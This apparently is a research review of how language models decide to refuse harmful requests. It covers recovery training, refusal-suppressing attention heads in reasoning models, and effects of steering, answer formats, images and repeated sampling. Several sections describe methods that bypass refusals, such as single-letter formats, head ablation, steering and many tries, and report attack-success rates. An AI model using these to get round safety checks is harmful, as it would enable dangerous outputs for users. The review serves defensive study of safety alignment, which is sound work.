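Developers can train a model to switch to a refusal after it has begun a harmful reply. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on artificial replies that began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. In tests that started the model on a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% to 57% of the time before this training and 3% to 5% afterwards. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

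Lyu and colleagues found that such recovery depends on where the harmful text appears. They gave Llama-2 three kinds of further training and tested it with 50 tokens of harmful text, placed either at the start of the reply or partway through a refusal. The figures are attack success rates:

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80% | 80% |
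| Refusals after a harmful start | 9% | 22% |
| Refusals after harmful text at varied positions | 11% | 3% |

The first row shows that a model well into a refusal can still follow a harmful passage that appears in its reply, so the latest words can outweigh the first ones. Training on varied positions made the model much better at returning to the refusal.

Other training methods change the later tokens without using such artificial replies. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard direct preference optimisation with a staged version. On average across three models, the staged version suppressed the unsafe tokens between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version.

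When a model keeps going after a harmful start, its activations may still contain information that the reply is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn at different points in a reply and read the activations there. The later the marker was inserted, the more clearly these activations separated harmful replies from harmless ones. Activations at the reply's own words separated them much less clearly. Without the marker, the information seems to have little effect on what the model writes next.

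### Making the model write its decision first

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses early commitment as a defence. Its models first write a short assessment of what the user wants, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply. When the researchers forced the decision to be "refuse", every reply was safe, even before extra training.

This makes training simple, because the reward can ignore the content of the reply. The model earns a point if its written decision matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows. Ma and colleagues trained on conversations over several turns, the setting where Park and colleagues' stopping rule had no effect:

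| | Llama-3.1-8B: original | After training | Qwen3-8B: original | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies in five multi-turn tests | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Over-refusal on XSB, a similar test | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

The instruction to write a decision accounts for some of the gain in safety. The instruction alone, without training, raised the share of safe replies to 66.3% in Llama and 71.8% in Qwen.

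The method's drawback is a large rise in refusals of harmless requests. The written decision also limits every reply to two options. Ma and colleagues tried adding a third, redirecting the user safely, but that version needed a judge model to score the replies. Models that reason before answering have a longer opening in which to commit to a decision or change it.

### Answers limited to a single letter

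A required answer format can directly determine the first token. Epifantsev and colleagues tested this with WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They compared open-ended versions of the questions, without answer options, to the originals plus an instruction to answer with one letter. Llama-3.1-8B often refused the open-ended versions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones.

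They then varied the instructions for 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. With the options listed but no required format, the probability that the reply would begin with "I" was about 0.5. Asking for only a letter lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Telling the model that the question was multiple choice, without asking for only a letter, left the probability of "I" between 0.34 and 0.52. Refusal was therefore suppressed by the instruction to give only a letter, and listing the options was not enough.

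The internal refusal signal was also weaker in multiple-choice form. At layer 11, open questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity to the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12. The multiple-choice versions scored 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. A separate set of harmful requests scored 0.34, so even the open questions were much closer to harmless requests. Cosine similarity also falls when an activation gains other content, so the projection onto the refusal direction may have changed by less than a factor of three.

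Epifantsev and colleagues propose that choosing a letter competes with refusal. They used a tuned lens, a tool that estimates the model's next-token prediction from a middle layer. In multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of "I" stayed near zero. In open questions, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11. However, the refusal signal in multiple-choice questions was already low at layer 11, before the letter emerged, so competition cannot explain that early difference. It more likely comes from how the model processes the instruction.

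Removing the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters' scores lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised that of "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect.

This result could occur without any recovery of the refusal signal. Suppose the four letters together have a probability of 99%, "I" has 0.75% and everything else has 0.25%. Lowering the letters' scores by 2 multiplies their weight by 0.135, which raises the probability of "I" to 5.2% even though its score has not changed. Reporting the score of "I" before and after the removal would show whether the push towards refusal grew.

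Qwen3-8B responded to the format instruction in the same way, but the internal evidence was weak. Its similarity to the refusal direction was near zero in both formats, and removing attention heads did not restore refusal.

Format may also explain part of the effect of software tools. In Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment, a compliant reply in the tool setting was a function call, which has a fixed form much like a required letter. Giving models the same tools but asking them to describe their next step in prose would help separate the effect of the format from that of the tools.

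## Reasoning models whose refusal signal collapses before the answer

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning between special markers before it answers. In an ordinary chat model, the first few words of the response mostly determine whether it refuses. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before its answer begins, so whether it refuses could be settled at the start of the reasoning, partway through it, or at the switch to the answer.

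In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that several poorly aligned models have an internal refusal signal that stays high through most of the reasoning, then collapses over the last few tokens before the answer. They call this collapse the refusal cliff.

### A refusal score for every token

Yin and colleagues trained a probe to predict refusal from the activation in the model's last layer:

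P(refusal) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w and b are learned numbers, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. The refusal examples were AdvBench requests that the model had refused, and the compliance examples were requests it had answered from UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations. Each activation came from the last token, after the reasoning and the markers that close it. With 256 training examples, the probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

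They then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. Because the reasoning varied greatly in length, they rescaled all positions to run from 0 to 100. In the poorly aligned models, the score climbed gradually, levelled off, then fell abruptly at the last few tokens. These tokens have almost the same wording every time because they only close the reasoning.

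The refusal score falls sharply before the answer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Qwen). DeepSeek made both by training smaller Llama and Qwen models to imitate the output of its large reasoning model R1. The score fell little or not at all in Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, which refuse harmful requests more reliably, and in models like these it sometimes rose at the end.

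The poorly aligned models scored about as high on the plateau as better-aligned models from the same families. Harmless requests ended with the same closing tokens but showed no cliff. Yin and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harmful requests but something suppresses the refusal just before the answer.

The closing tokens cannot be the whole cause of the fall in the refusal signal, because its size also depends on how much reasoning comes before it. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted the closing tokens and made the model answer, the signal fell less and the model refused more often.

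### Attention heads that suppress refusal

Since the closing tokens have fixed wording, anything specific to the request has to reach them through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore isolated what each attention head adds to the activation at the cliff and applied the probe to that contribution alone. For example, if the probe's weights are w = (0.6, 0.8) and a head adds (−1, −2), the head lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Most heads had little effect, but a few in the deeper layers, which Yin and colleagues call refusal suppression heads, pushed strongly against refusal. The amplifiers in Frank's gate circuit have the opposite effect, adding to the push towards refusal.

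The researchers then removed the most suppressive heads by setting their outputs to zero. Removing 10% of heads more than doubled the probe's refusal score at the last token. Removing 3% brought the attack success rate below 10%. If these percentages refer to all the heads in the model, 3% is about 31 of R1-Llama's 1,024.

This is good evidence that the heads matter, but weaker evidence that they matter at the cliff. Yin and colleagues chose the heads by what they do at the closing tokens, but their formula scales a head's output at every token. Removing the heads might therefore change the model's reasoning from the first sentence onward. A stricter test would let the intact model write its reasoning, then remove the heads only at the closing tokens.

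Attack success also counts only harmful answers, so garbled text would count as an improvement. Yin and colleagues limited this test to 3% of heads because removing too many can make the text incoherent. Removing the same number of random heads would show how much of the improvement comes from general damage to the model.

### Repair with 700 examples

If a model already recognises harm, a little training might be enough to make it refuse. To choose the training data, Yin and colleagues measured the cliff for each example as the plateau score minus the final score. A request that falls from 0.95 to 0.10 has a cliff of 0.85. They took the 700 examples with the largest cliffs from a training set of about 40,000 and compared them with other selections. The figures are attack success rates on two test sets, JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak:

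| Training examples | Number | JailbreakBench: R1-Llama | JailbreakBench: R1-Qwen | WildJailbreak: R1-Llama | WildJailbreak: R1-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Chosen by a judge model | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Largest cliffs | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

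On JailbreakBench, which contains plain harmful requests, 700 examples worked nearly as well as 40,000. The gap was wider on WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the request. The smaller set lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by only 1.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 points for the full set.

The table does not show that cliff size makes the examples effective, because each method chose a different number of them. A random set of 700 might also have done well. Small training sets can evidently be enough without any probe. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples assembled without using the cliff, cut attack success on another set of harmful requests from 37.3% to 0.3% in R1-Llama and from 49.2% to 0.2% in R1-Qwen.

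The plateau may also add little to the selection. If nearly all harmful requests have a high plateau, ranking them by cliff size is almost the same as ranking them by final score, and both rankings select requests the model is about to answer. Training on the 700 requests with the lowest final scores would show whether the plateau helps.

Yin and colleagues do not report over-refusal either. After training on STAR-1, refusals of harmless questions in XSTest rose from 5.2% to 25.2% in R1-Llama and from 13.2% to 41.6% in R1-Qwen. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tried six training methods on four other reasoning models and mostly found the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Training only on examples that call for refusal could teach a model to refuse more often in general, which would lower attack success without restoring any lost refusal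 signal.

### Does the plateau show refusal or harm?

In the probe's training data, the model refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one. The probe could therefore separate the two groups by detecting harm, refusal or both. It was also trained only on final tokens, while the plateau comes from readings in the middle of the reasoning.

A small example shows how this could produce a cliff in a model that was never going to refuse. Let h be 1 if the activation represents harm and 0 if not, and let r be 1 if it represents refusal. Suppose the probe's log-odds are 6h + 2r − 4, so it relies mostly on harm:

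| Activation | h | r | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful request, last token (training) | 1 | 1 | 98% |
| Answered harmless request, last token (training) | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Harmful request the model will answer, mid-reasoning | 1 | 0 | 88% |
| The same request at the closing tokens, if the harm signal fades | 0 | 0 | 2% |

The probe classifies its training data perfectly, but even with no refusal signal, its score falls from 88% to 2% when the harm signal fades. If the refusal signal vanished and the harm signal stayed, the score would fall only from 98% to 88%. The harm signal could plausibly fade, since Chowdhury and colleagues found that under roleplay it persisted at the request's tokens but weakened where the reply begins.

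Independent measurements are more consistent with the plateau tracking whether a request is harmful than whether the model will refuse it. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used two probes on Qwen3-4B. One compared harmful requests with harmless ones, and the other compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. The readings for harmful and harmless requests were clearly separate throughout, but the readings for refused and answered requests overlapped during the reasoning. However, Yan and colleagues averaged over many reasoning tokens, which could hide a signal present at only some of them. Yin and colleagues also saw little or no cliff in the Qwen3 model they tested.

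Ri and colleagues looked directly at how well activations separate reasoning that ends in refusal from reasoning that ends in compliance. Their measure at each position is

J = (distance between the two groups' averages)² / (variance within the groups)

In all nine models they tested, including R1-Llama, J was high at the first token of the reasoning, low through the middle and high again at the end. The activations therefore distinguish the two outcomes least well in the middle of the reasoning, where Yin and colleagues inferred a steady disposition to refuse.

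Some of that dip may come from the variety of the text. Halfway through, one piece of reasoning may be about the law while another lists materials, which increases the variance within each group. If the averages are 2 apart and the variance is 4, J is 1. If the variance rises to 16 and the averages stay 2 apart, J falls to 0.25. The refusal signal may therefore still be present during the dip, but the dip doesn't support the claim of a plateau.

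*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a paper on probes that read answers out of reasoning, reports that a probe can detect an answer because the model is about to mention it, even if the model has not settled on it. This caveat applies to all of these results. A refusal probe might score high because the model is about to write that the request is illegal, which it can do and still comply.

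### A fall across tokens

Even if the score does track refusal, two features of the graph make its fall look steeper. The probe's score is a probability, which hardly changes while the log-odds are far from zero. Suppose the log-odds fall by 2 at every step:

| Log-odds | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | 99.97% | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |

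A steady decline in log-odds looks like a plateau followed by a sudden drop when plotted as a probability. Rescaling token positions to a 0 to 100 axis exaggerates the effect. If the reasoning is 1,000 tokens long, each unit on the axis covers ten tokens, so a decline spread over the last ten tokens looks vertical. Plotting the log-odds against actual token positions would remove both distortions.

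The cliff is a sudden drop in the refusal signal across the tokens of one reply, so it is not evidence of a threshold between less and more harmful requests. To learn whether the two are related, researchers would have to measure the cliff on requests of gradually increasing harm and see whether it disappears abruptly at some level or shrinks steadily.

### Opening sentences that decide the outcome

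Probes show where an outcome can be read, but not necessarily where it is decided. To find that point, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) had models finish a reply many times from different points in the reasoning.

They started with 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline, and four models. For each prompt, a model wrote five pieces of reasoning and then five answers from each. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and specific compliance). If one piece of reasoning always leads to 0 and another always leads to 1, the scores vary a lot across the prompt's 25 answers but not at all among answers that share the same reasoning. Many prompts behaved roughly like this. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the standard deviation among answers that shared the same reasoning averaged only 0.003.

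Yamaguchi and colleagues then picked prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, requiring a standard deviation of at least 0.43 in the scores of all of a prompt's answers. If every score were 0 or 1, this would mean a refusal rate between about 25% and 75%, so these prompts lie near the threshold. For 32 such prompts per model, they kept the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point.

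In R1-Llama, the variation collapsed early, often after a single sentence. On one request about identity theft, replies that began by describing someone else asking the question averaged a score of 0.00 over 15 replies. An opening with nearly the same content, in which the model treated the problem as its own, led to 0.98. Another first-person opening scored only 0.18, so the wording did not fully predict the outcome. The same openings had broadly similar effects in R1-Qwen, which was distilled from the same teacher model.

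This response to a small change in text is much more abrupt than the cliff, and greedy decoding cannot explain it because the replies were sampled. But Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts on which the reasoning made a large difference, so the results don't show how often one sentence matters. For GPT-OSS-20B, tested on its own set of such prompts, the outcome instead settled gradually during the reasoning. OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety rules, whereas the R1 models learned by imitation. GPT-OSS-20B is also larger, so training may not be the only reason for the difference.

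### What the first token can predict

Ri and colleagues could predict refusal even earlier. A probe reading the activation at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, with a score of 0.84 to 0.95 depending on the model (0.5 is guessing). Knowing only which word that token was gave almost no help in predicting refusal.

This can be consistent with GPT-OSS-20B's gradual decisions, even though it was one of their four main models, because Ri and colleagues compared different prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues compared different replies to the same prompt. Suppose a model always refuses or always answers each of 90% of prompts, and refuses the other 10% at random half the time. A probe that only recognised the prompt would be right on all of the first group and half of the second, or 95% overall, even if every random decision happened late in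 the reasoning. The activation at the first token can hardly predict those decisions, because it is identical whenever the prompt and the first token are the same.

In another test, Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so the score is 0 when all the answers match and 1 when they split evenly. After 20% of the reasoning, average disagreement was below 0.2. They take this to mean that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome.

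Agreement among the eight answers does not establish that. If a prompt had q = 0 after 20% of the reasoning and q = 1 at the end, the answers would agree at both points even though the outcome had reversed. Their sentence-level test is more convincing. They found places where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, then drew 100 answers from before and after each switch. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no significant difference, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

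Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues report in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) that redirecting a few early steps of a model's reasoning with short safety reminders usually kept the rest of the reasoning safe. Prompts to think again that didn't mention safety were not enough.

### A collapse at the first token

*First Token Matters* reports that the refusal signal drops at the start of the reasoning, whereas the cliff comes at the end. Yang, Yu and colleagues compared R1-Llama, R1-Qwen and a larger R1 model with ordinary chat models from the same families. They projected the activations onto refusal directions taken from the chat models. The projections were fairly similar while the models processed a harmful prompt, but at the first generated token they fell sharply in the reasoning models and stayed high in the chat models.

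They measured how much the gap between the two models widened at that token, as a share of the average absolute value of the readings. For example, if the chat model stays at 2 while the reasoning model falls from 1.5 to −0.5, the gap grows from 0.5 to 2.5. The average absolute value of the four readings is 1.5, so the widening is 2/1.5 = 133%. The gap widened by 189% for R1-Llama, 100% for the larger model and 20% for R1-Qwen. A bigger drop does not mean a less safe model, since R1-Qwen gave more harmful answers than R1-Llama.

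The comparison is also between different kinds of text, since an ordinary model's first token may begin a refusal, while a reasoning model's begins its reasoning. The R1 models nearly always opened with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. The researchers found their refusal directions through heads that affect the choice between "I" and "Sure", so opening with "Okay" might lower the reading whether or not the model later refuses. R1-Llama's reading also dropped on harmless requests.

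Their interventions are stronger evidence that the opening matters. They inserted a safety-related word or phrase, or a refusal direction, at the first token:

| Change at the first token | Attack success: R1-Llama | Attack success: R1-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| The word "Safety" | 4.5% | 20.1% |
| Refusal direction added | 7.4% | 15.0% |

They also trained an artificial token to make R1-Llama safer, and its effect depended heavily on its position. Placed at the start of the reasoning, it lowered attack success to 2.2%, but a version trained for the start of the prompt left it at 41.9%.

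An opening that makes a model safer doesn't prove that the usual opening caused the harm, because the new one may offset a different cause. Some of the safety gain also came from refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones. An eight-token safety phrase raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5.2% to 22.4% in R1-Llama and from 13.2% to 38.0% in R1-Qwen.

### Written reasoning that resists steering

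Between the opening and the answer, the reasoning itself can hold an outcome in place. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, gave R1-Llama 100 harmful requests that it refused, then steered it towards compliance while changing what happened to the reasoning:

| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% to 43% |
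| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

Removing the original reasoning made steering much more effective, so that text had been helping to sustain the refusal. The last row shows that text written under steering can make the model comply even after the steering stops. Yang, Meier and colleagues infer that the activations and the text each contribute to the refusal. A single threshold would also fit these results if steering and the rewritten text each removed part of the refusal margin.

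The starting point is surprising because Yin and colleagues measured 32.0% attack success for the same model on JailbreakBench, the source of these requests. Differences in decoding or scoring may explain the gap. The percentages come from only one model, and the classifier that produced them agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 test replies.

Reasoning can also increase compliance. When Yan and colleagues switched reasoning on in four Qwen3 models, all four gave harmful answers more often, with the rate rising from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-parameter model. When reasoning is off, the software leaves an empty span between the opening and closing reasoning markers. In Qwen3-4B, some attention heads attended strongly to this span when the model refused, and removing them lowered the refusal readings there more than removing random heads did.

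Yan and colleagues interpret this as attention moving away from reasoning that would justify compliance. Part of the shift is automatic, because a model that is reasoning has no empty span to attend to. The heads are mostly in the lower layers, whereas Yin and colleagues' suppression heads are in the deeper ones, so the two papers probably describe different components.

### Start, middle or end

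Yin, Ri, Yamaguchi and both Yang groups all studied R1-Llama, so it is the best model for comparing their findings. For this model, the causal evidence is strongest for the start of the reasoning. Changing the first sentence can reverse the outcome of a borderline request, and inserting one word removes most harmful answers. The middle of the reasoning maintains that outcome and sometimes changes it, since Yin and colleagues got more refusals by cutting the reasoning short. GPT-OSS-20B is the main case in which the middle has a large effect on whether the model refuses.

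The cliff at the end could then be where a probe trained on final tokens first detects an outcome set earlier. The closing tokens collect information from the reasoning through attention. If the reasoning was leading to an answer, their activations will resemble those of answered requests, and the score will drop. The drop could be sudden even if nothing at that point determined the outcome.

Two experiments on replies that end in harmful answers could separate these roles. In the first, researchers would keep the reasoning word for word and block the suppression heads only at the closing tokens. If the model then refused often, the end of the reasoning would have its own causal role. In the second, they would leave the heads active, replace the first sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue. If both the cliff and the harmful answer disappeared, the cliff would result from how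 the reasoning began.

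## Whether the threshold holds under steering and small input changes

Inserting a safety phrase made R1-Llama safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Developers can instead steer a model to refuse fewer harmless requests. It should still refuse harmful ones, and whether it does depends on how far those requests lie from the threshold.

### Steering against over-refusal

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested five steering methods on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One method takes the steering vector from the difference between average activations, and another takes it from a probe's weights. Two others train the vector so that the steered model gives better replies. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, removes a direction instead of adding one. It starts with the direction that separates alarming but harmless requests from ordinary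 ones, and subtracts the part that also separates harmful requests from ordinary ones. Ablating what is left should reduce over-refusal without affecting justified refusals.

In the main experiment, the training examples for the other four methods also included refusals of harmful requests, to help preserve those refusals. Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with alarming but harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. They then tested general ability, safety on plain harmful requests and safety on harmful requests with jailbreak text in front. The last test combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 requests. A classifier scored the safety of the replies, with 1 as the safest score. The ranges below cover all five methods:

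| Model | Compliance with alarming but harmless requests | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 88–94% | 0.97 → 0.87–0.98 | 0.55 → 0.25–0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 88–94% | 0.88 → 0.85–0.93 | 0.60 → 0.42–0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 84–100% | 0.95 → 0.87–0.96 | 0.92 → 0.77–0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72–81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44–0.50 |

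Only one of the 20 combinations of model and method, a trained vector in Qwen, did significantly worse on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Its accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 62% to 33%. Safety on plain harmful requests fell significantly in four combinations, by 7 to 10 points. With a jailbreak added, safety fell in all 20, by 5 to 30 points.

Including refusals of harmful requests in the training examples gave little protection. Without them, safety under jailbreaks fell by 9 to 32 points. Goyal and Daumé found the same weakness under shifted conditions when they steered models to reduce faithfulness hallucinations, which are statements unsupported by the supplied material.

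Steering for an unrelated purpose can also weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that one automated jailbreak method succeeded 20% of the time without steering, 34% with steering towards compliance, and 26% with steering that only made the model write in JSON, a data format. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that steering in arbitrary directions can weaken refusal too.

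### Why plain harmful requests hide the change

Standard safety tests use obviously harmful requests, which lie far from the threshold. Suppose steering lowers every request's log-odds of a safe reply by 1. The chance of a safe reply then falls from 97% to 92% for a request far from the threshold, but from 55% to 31% for one close to it.

These numbers are close to the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with the difference-in-means vector lowered its safety score from 0.97 to 0.93 on plain requests and from 0.55 to 0.27 on jailbroken ones. If the scores are shares of safe replies, the log-odds of a safe reply fell by 0.9 and 1.2, respectively. Steering may therefore have weakened refusal by similar amounts for both kinds of request, and the loss may be obvious only for the jailbroken ones because they were close to the threshold.

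Harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses also lie near the threshold, on the refusal side. Steering strong enough to move them across will move disguised harmful requests across too, unless the steering direction separates the two.

In Gemma, all five steering methods made replies to plain harmful requests safer but replies to jailbroken ones less safe, so a uniform push doesn't explain the effects of steering in every model.

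Goyal and Daumé suggest a reason. They plotted activations at the last prompt token along the two directions of greatest variation. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that increases compliance for activations in the harmless region would then also act on the jailbroken requests.

However, Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt already reflect the reply the model is about to give. Many of these jailbreaks worked even without steering, so some of the jailbroken requests may have activations close to those of harmless requests because the model was about to answer them. Plotting only the jailbroken requests that the unsteered model refused would remove this problem.

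They considered only plain harmful requests when choosing the steering strength, which may have made matters worse. Steering barely affects the model's responses to these requests, so they give little reason to avoid a strong setting. Adding jailbroken requests at that stage is an obvious remedy, but Goyal and Daumé warn that it may not protect against new kinds of attack.

### Sensitivity and criterion

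Changing the input can also move a threshold, without access to the model's activations. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* tested this by attaching a plain white picture to requests that don't mention a picture. The test used 1,319 alarming but harmless requests and 655 harmful ones, with greedy decoding.

Signal detection theory turns the two refusal rates into a separation and a threshold. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F is the share of harmless ones and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, the two numbers are:

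d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The sensitivity, d′, is the separation. The criterion, c, is the threshold, so a lower c means more refusals.

One version of the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, called Clean, refused 61.8% of the harmful requests and 20.9% of the harmless ones without an image. Since z(61.8%) = 0.30 and z(20.9%) = −0.81,

d′ = 0.30 + 0.81 = 1.11

c = −½ (0.30 − 0.81) = 0.25

With the blank image, the refusal rates fell to 29.3% and 4.8%. Sensitivity stayed almost the same, at 1.12, while the criterion rose to 1.10. The model still told the two sets apart about as well as before, but its threshold for refusing was much higher.

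Other models moved in the opposite direction, and some changed in sensitivity as well:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% | 1.11 → 1.12 | 0.25 → 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% | 2.42 → 2.44 | 0.48 → −0.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% | 1.53 → 1.19 | −0.52 → −1.25 |
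| Pixtral 12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% | 1.76 → 1.01 | 0.92 → 1.21 |

The researchers tested 17 models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, giving 22 settings. The image made ten settings stricter and seven looser, and the other five showed no clear shift. The stricter settings were both Kimi-VL models, four Qwen3-VL models (2B, 4B, 8B and 32B), Gemma 3 12B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, the Mixed version of LLaVA, and InternVL3.5 with reasoning on. The looser ones were both settings of MiMo-VL, LLaVA Clean, Pixtral, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B, GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning on, and InternVL3.5 with reasoning off.

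The paper does not explain what determines the direction. The model's architecture alone cannot determine it, because the two versions of LLaVA moved in opposite directions, and InternVL3.5 changed direction when reasoning was switched on.

The picture's content made little difference. Across the 22 settings, the shift produced by an ordinary photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift produced by the blank image. Meaningless text of the same length did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where the comparison was possible.

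Estimates of d′ and c also help interpret the steering results. Steering with the difference-in-means vector cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of alarming but harmless requests from 16% to 8%. Using the model's safety score on plain harmful requests as a stand-in for H, d′ stays at about 2.88 while c rises from −0.44 to −0.04. By this rough measure, steering moved the threshold without making the model better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, d′ rose from 2.17 to 2.64, so steering did improve the separation, at least for plain requests.

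Written instructions can shift the criterion too. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. The average criterion was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models moved in that direction. Average sensitivity varied nearly as much, from 2.25 under prompts that stressed evidence to 2.46 under prompts that stressed answering, but the direction of the differences was not consistent across models. The results are weaker for the three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each answered only 28 to 30 of the requests.

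### A shift that starts after the request

A higher threshold and a weaker harm signal would change H and F in the same way, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish them. The position of the image helps in 19 of the 22 settings, where it came after the request and so could not alter the activations at the request's tokens. A harm signal read at those tokens would be identical with and without the image, yet refusals shifted clearly in 14 of those 19 settings.

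The image must therefore act on later steps, between reading the request and writing the reply. When the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the image, the shift shrank or disappeared in four of the five models they tested. (In the two LLaVA models the image comes first, so there it could also have changed how the model read the request.)

In Qwen3-VL-8B they also measured the average change that the image made to the activation at the last token of the prompt. They then added that change to requests without an image:

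| Harmless requests | Refused out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No image | 44 |
| No image, image's change added | 65 |
| No image, random change added | 39 |
| Blank image | 81 |
| Blank image, image's change removed | 64 |
| Blank image, random change removed | 79 |

So a change at one token and one layer reproduced about half of the image's effect. The method is ordinary steering, except that the vector comes from a blank image instead of harmful requests. Recording the refusal margins with and without the image would show how far the threshold moved, which refusal rates under greedy decoding cannot show.

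### Many tries at the same request

A request can also get past a threshold that never moves. If a model complies 2% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

The calculation assumes that every request has the same 2% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try. The result also depends on how much that chance varies between requests. If half of the requests have a 4% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 2%, but only 49% of requests get a harmful answer within 100 tries.

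Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models this spread with an idea from physics, the trap model, in which a particle sits in a hollow until a random kick takes it over the edge. A reply starts in a safe basin and becomes harmful if it crosses into an unsafe one. The way across is a narrow passage with a ridge in it. Each small random variation of the prompt sets the height of the ridge, and each sampled reply is a separate attempt to cross. The chance of crossing is

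p = exp(−A − E/T)

where A describes how narrow the passage is, E is the height of the ridge and T is the temperature. With A = 1.8, E = 2.1 and T = 1, the chance is 2%. If another variation of the same prompt lowers E to 1, it rises to 6%.

In the model, each reply ends in one of two basins, so outcomes are abrupt even though the probability p changes smoothly with A and E. Biroli found two separate clusters when projecting replies onto a safety direction. This only modestly supports the basins, because the direction came from a judge's labels for the same kinds of reply and was chosen to separate them.

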